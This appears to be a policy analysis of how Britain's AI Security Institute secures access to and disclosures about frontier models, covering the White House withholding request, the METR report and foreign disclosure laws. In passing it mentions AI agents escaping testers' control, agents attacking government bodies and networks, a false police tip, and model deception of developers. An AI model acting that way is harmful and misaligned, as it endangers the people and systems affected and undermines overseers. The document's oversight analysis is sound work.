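|---|---|---|
| Task length | Anyone with suitable tasks | The developer, or a tester with access |
| Capabilities index | Anyone with benchmark results | The developer, or a tester with access |
| Pretraining loss | Mostly the developer | The developer |
| Speed-up of research | Can't be measured from the model alone | The developer, or an evaluator working inside the company |

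A developer has the best data and the most to lose from what the data show. AISI runs its own tests and has no commercial interest in the results, but it sees only the models that companies release or give it access to. METR saw more at Anthropic than AISI is known to have seen at any company, but Anthropic decided what METR could examine and what it could publish.

Tying disclosure to the speed of progress creates a circular problem. Officials need internal information to judge whether a company's progress is fast enough to require more disclosure, and that information is much of what the extra disclosure would contain. A company could decline to provide it on the grounds that nobody has shown its progress is fast enough.

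The simplest solution is to have every frontier developer regularly report a few measures of speed, however slow its progress. Each quarter, AISI could ask for the latest model's loss on a common text, the best internal score on an agreed index, and the date when staff began using the company's strongest model. This would depart slightly from proportionality, but it would add little work, because a frontier developer almost certainly has all three already. AISI could also ask further questions in response to public signals. For example, it should have responded to OpenAI's loss curve by asking other developers for theirs, whatever its own tests showed.

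Officials may not need to know which research methods are working if an evaluator they trust has examined the data inside the company and can tell them whether progress has doubled. METR's report came close to this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes going further by embedding evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would monitor how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power. Using several organisations would make it harder for the company to influence all of them. But Anthropic would presumably still choose the evaluators, and the check it dropped during METR's visit concerned the allocation of computing power.

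Anthropic wanted the redactions in METR's report to keep the evidence from rival developers. AISI could ask for an unredacted copy, and Anthropic would need a different reason to refuse. AISI isn't a rival, and rivals would learn nothing if AISI kept the copy secret. AISI does not appear to have said whether it has seen one. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic, a power AISI lacks.

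## Whether a country can secure access to foreign developers' models

Byrne's business committee, a group of British MPs, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report on 27 November 2026, and the company refused a week later. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material could help rivals, the same reason Anthropic gave for the redactions. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that the risk of helping rivals was a reason not to publish the report but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to MPs in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

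Commons committees can order people in Britain to produce documents, but the House has not fined anyone since 1666, and its orders don't extend to Anthropic's head office in San Francisco. The committee, like AISI, therefore depends on Anthropic's willingness to help. In September, AISI found that its access could also depend on the White House.

### From Mythos 5.1 to the reversal

*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. American testing bodies had received the model before the launch, but AISI had not. Jones reported that Anthropic's announcement limited use to "a set of US organisations" for now and said the company was working with the US government to offer the model more widely.

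The limit on customers doesn't explain why AISI didn't get to test the latest model before release. Anthropic had also restricted the previous version, Mythos 5, to selected American organisations, and AISI had tested that one (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

The British government said little in public. Narayan had told Parliament in January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI tests, according to Parallel Parliament. The public therefore learned about the missing test from the Financial Times, about a week after the launch.

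On 22 September, Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations. The same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) adds in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. A senior American official told Politico that the developers were American and that the US government had applied the same policy to each new frontier model.

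Anthropic appeared to have already complied with the request by withholding Mythos 5.1. It is less clear what OpenAI did. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats the request as covering the models released on 22 September, but OpenAI declined to comment. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

The official's account of the policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's recent testing. AISI had access to Mythos 5 in July and GPT-6 Astra around the start of September. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking abilities as "critical", the highest level in its safety framework. American agencies may have finished reviewing both models before AISI received them. If they hadn't, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

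On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the ban. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied privately. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, it grows by about 20% in 40 days.

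The government does not seem to have said whether AISI then received Mythos 5.1. AISI's other work with Anthropic continued. In early September, the company was still reviewing the transcripts of AISI's July incident, and on 23 October it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside AISI's report. So AISI could work with Anthropic on an old model without having access to the new one.

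### The American case for going first

The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Models like Mythos can find security holes in software faster than people can repair them, so anyone who gets such a model early can use it to fix their own systems or attack someone else's. Each extra organisation with access could leak the model or details of the holes it has found. On this view, a country whose companies built the model may reasonably repair its own networks first, and a short delay does its allies little harm.

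Recent events support the worry about leaks. In April, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post. Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. AISI had also lost control of Mythos 5 agents less than six weeks before Anthropic launched the next version. That incident would have been a better reason for asking AISI to wait than the companies' nationality, but the American official did not mention it.

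Delay also hurts defenders, though. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that when the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June, security chiefs and researchers wrote that the move hurt defenders more than attackers. They also wrote that other leading models shared the weakness that had prompted the restriction. British hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, and a tester in London may find a flaw that a tester in Maryland missed. Foreign governments are also exposed to American models whether or not they have tested them. Breese mentions reports that agents built by American developers had attacked government bodies in Australia and Canada.

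AISI also normally runs its tests on the developer's computers, which adds less risk than giving another organisation a copy of the model. But a tester using a version without safeguards could still do serious damage.

The length of the American review matters more than who goes first. An executive order that Trump signed in June set out a plan for a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the US government 30 days before a broader release, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. If AISI had to wait until American agencies had used all 30 days, it would start testing on the day of release. If the agencies had only a ten-day head start, AISI would have 20 days before release, enough for its light tests and probably some of the standard ones. The two governments could agree on such a head start without settling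 their wider disagreement about regulation.

### A second government's goodwill

A developer may be willing to share a model with AISI but withhold it because its own government asks. Supporters of the voluntary approach usually treat access as a matter between AISI and the developer alone.

Anthropic had good reason to take the September request seriously even without a formal order, because the government had already restricted its models once and might do so again if the company refused. On 12 June, the Commerce Department had barred anyone who wasn't a US national from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and allied countries' cyber defenders. Anthropic suspended both models in response, and the department lifted the ban on 30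 June.

The same month, OpenAI limited a release at the administration's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that by August, both companies needed government approval for the lists of partners that received their strongest cyber models. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the arrangement disagreed.

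SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that White House officials met AI companies privately on 4 August to discuss a framework for reviewing models before launch, and had no plan to publish the details. British ministers can't easily plan around unpublished US rules.

The interruption also ended through goodwill, much faster than Parliament could have passed a law. But nobody has said publicly whether Britain offered anything in return, and the White House could make the same request again at any time.

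The episode weakens one argument against legislation. Reynolds warned that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed a law, but Britain lost access to at least one model without having passed a law. Legislation could still make a future interruption longer, especially if the White House saw the law as an attack on American companies.

### Whether a British law would have helped

Many proposals would apply to models sold in Britain. Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there, so a law drafted that way might not have covered it. But Mythos 5.1 shares an underlying model with Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available. Parliament could have covered both by applying the duty to the underlying model whenever a developer sells any version of it in Britain. The European Commission's guidelines similarly treat what a developer builds from one large pretraining run as a single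 model.

Such a law might well have changed what happened in September. The White House had made a request, and a company legally required to give AISI the model could have replied that it had no choice. The administration would then have had to drop the request or issue a formal order, which would have been more public and easier to challenge in court. Anthropic might also have delayed selling Fable 5.1 in Britain until the American review was over, which would have given AISI its test but made British customers wait.

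A British law would have done much less to overcome the June ban. According to an article on the Office of Rep. Liccardo's website, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports of technology that a foreign military or spy agency might obtain. Breaking American export controls can be a crime, so a company that couldn't comply with both the ban and a British law would almost certainly comply with the ban. Britain could fine the company or stop it from selling in the country, but neither would give AISI access to the model.

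A law that allows fines on American companies is also hard to enforce. Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 under the Online Safety Act for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, staff and paying customers in Britain, so they would have much more to lose than 4chan by refusing to pay.

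Duties to provide information would probably survive a dispute like September's better than a duty to provide models. The White House asked companies to hold back models but, as far as anyone has reported, did not ask them to conceal incidents or the dates of training runs. A report that an agent has broken into a British company's network needn't contain anything that would help a foreign army, so Washington would have less reason to block it. A British law could also require a developer to tell AISI promptly when a foreign government had asked it to withhold a model, unless that government's law prohibited the disclosure.

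### What other jurisdictions require

The European Union and two American states have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers. The table compares these laws with the proposals before Congress and the accord that Trump and six companies signed in September.

| Measure | What developers disclose | To whom | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Notice of very large models, a report on each model's risks, and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Notice within two weeks; report by the time of sale; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
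| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, critical incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | The public gets the framework and model reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the rest | Model report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life; summaries normally every three months | Up to $1 million per violation |
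| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and safety incidents | The public gets the framework; an office in the Department of Financial Services gets the incident reports | From 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Three federal proposals, none yet law | Models and evidence for government evaluations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release, under the strictest bill | The government could block dangerous models |
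| White House accord | Findings of internal and external auditors | A committee of each company's board | Companies hire the external auditors by 31 December 2026 | None |

The EU has the strongest powers in force. A developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of knowing that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so this notice can arrive long before the model goes on sale. The AI Office can also demand documents and, for models on the European market, access to evaluate them itself. Under the AI Act's timetable, the AI Office's power to fine developers began on 2 August 2026.

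The deadlines of 2 to 15 days come from the code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta refused to sign, but the act itself still requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

EU law did not give European governments early access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that in May they were still seeking models like it for their own security testing. The AI Act's enforcement powers had not yet begun, so this isn't a fair test of them. But the act gives the AI Office the right to evaluate a model only once it is on the market, and that gap would also matter in Britain.

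Under California's law, a state emergency office receives regular summaries of how developers assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. AISI is not publicly known to receive such summaries. However, the law defines a critical incident narrowly. The definition covers loss of control only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers a few other cases, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic probably had no duty under this definition to report the break-ins it disclosed in July or the false tip to the Philadelphia police. British MPs who want reports of near-misses would need a broader definition.

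New York's 72-hour deadline is much tighter than California's usual 15 days, but both states' fines are small. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a company from withholding something that could delay a launch. Embarrassment may still deter it, because the company would have broken a law as well as a promise.

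The three federal proposals would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would let the government evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

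Anthropic drafted its own federal bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it would be better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Any of the federal proposals could affect AISI's access. If American law required a review before release, the White House's request in September could become a routine part of every launch. AISI would then need Congress to let the American regulator share models or findings with allies, and its position would be much weaker if it asked only after the law had passed.

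### The accord and the October announcement

Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, five days after Politico's report. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document that calls for four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee all this.

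The accord is not legally binding, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Even if every company kept its promise, AISI might learn nothing, because the auditors report their findings to the company's own board and the accord does not require anyone to send them to a government.

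Ten days later, on 9 October, Trump's AI task force went further and said that developers "must report security incidents with their AI models", in the words of a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. Congress had passed no law to support this requirement, and the story mentions no penalty. Within days, the White House and some of the leading companies had released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Londono (2026) describes as voluntary in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The reporting rule therefore seems to rest on the companies' agreement and their wish to stay on good terms with the administration. After the export ban in June, that may be enough to make them comply, but foreign governments can't enforce the rule and have no right to see the reports.

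### What Britain has to offer

Britain's most obvious leverage is its market. But Britain accounts for only about 3% of the world's economic output, compared with about a sixth for the EU, so a developer would lose much less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU. A British duty that differed from the European one would give companies a reason to delay British launches. Britain could instead ask for a copy of whatever a developer already sends the EU's AI Office. The company would have no new reports to write, so it would find it hard to justify refusing on grounds of cost.

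The British government is also a customer. It plans to use frontier AI to protect its departments from cyber-attacks, according to Butcher, and could refuse to buy models that AISI hasn't tested. This leverage will shrink if the departments come to rely on a particular model, because they would lose their defences if the government stopped buying it.

Expertise probably helps a country secure access more than market size does. Olson (2026) argued in May, in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. AISI is much better funded than its American counterpart, and companies have strengthened their safeguards because of its reports. But OpenAI and Anthropic could get similar help from private evaluators, and AISI's expertise did not prevent the September request, though it may have helped Narayan argue for the reversal.

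Britain also has Google DeepMind. A British court can reach its London headquarters, staff and records much more easily than Anthropic's. But Google, DeepMind's parent, is American, and the London headquarters apparently didn't put DeepMind's models outside Washington's influence, since Butcher includes the company among the developers whose access the White House restored.

Other countries share Britain's problem. The AI Security Institute agreed to work more closely with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and published a joint statement with Germany in June. Developers and the White House would find it harder to refuse a joint request from several allies than one from Britain alone. But Britain would have to accept common terms, and the US government might see a request that included the EU as an EU attempt to regulate American companies.

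### Sharing between institutes

If institutes shared their findings, each country would need less access of its own. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to share information about the capabilities and risks of advanced models, and their institutes' later joint work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards shows that they can cooperate on sensitive material. The agreement did not prevent the September request. If American testers passed their results on Mythos 5.1 to AISI, British officials lost much less than they otherwise would have, but nobody has said publicly whether the results were shared.

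Sharing a secret with more institutes increases the risk of a leak. Suppose, for example, that each institute has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. With ten institutes, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. When the chance for each institute is small, the total risk grows almost in proportion to the number of institutes. A developer that trusts AISI may therefore still refuse to give it something that nine other governments would see.

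Institutes can reduce the risk by sharing less detail. A finding that a model can complete a 32-step attack would be useful to every allied government but of little use to a criminal. Only the developer and a few testers need to know the exact prompt that defeats the model's safeguards. Intelligence agencies already require anyone who receives a secret to get the originator's permission before passing it on. If developers had the same right over their material, they might share more with AISI, though they could also use that right to keep embarrassing results from other governments.

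The new laws do little to help Britain obtain confidential reports. California lets its officials pass incident reports to the federal government and to other state bodies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. Even if Britain signed such an arrangement, AISI might not qualify, because it isn't a regulator. The separate regulator that MPs have proposed probably would qualify.

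### Depending less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that AISI has been highly effective, but argue that it can no longer take early access for granted and should do more work that doesn't depend on it. They want it to help Britain's AI assurance companies grow, partly by supporting Inspect, its free model-testing software, which other institutes already use. AISI could also help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could then certify firms that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest research on ways to verify claims about AI and to identify and trace the actions of AI agents.

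Some of this would strengthen AISI's position with developers. If companies and institutes around the world used British testing methods, a developer would gain more from having AISI's experts check its model. Better verification could also let outsiders confirm a company's claims without seeing its secrets, which might have helped with the METR report.

None of it would show officials what an unreleased model can do. AISI can still test most models after release, as it does with Chinese ones, but by then it has missed the best chance to get safeguards changed. It could not simply buy access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic limited the model to American organisations even after launch. If developers limit more of their strongest models to partners that Washington approves, governments will learn less of what they need to know from testing after release.

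Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. Every researcher who helps an assurance company is unavailable to test the next model, and AISI can't rebuild a testing team in the few weeks before a launch. AISI would do better to keep that team and give it other work during an interruption, such as testing open models or preparing harder tasks. It could then start testing a withheld model the day it arrived.
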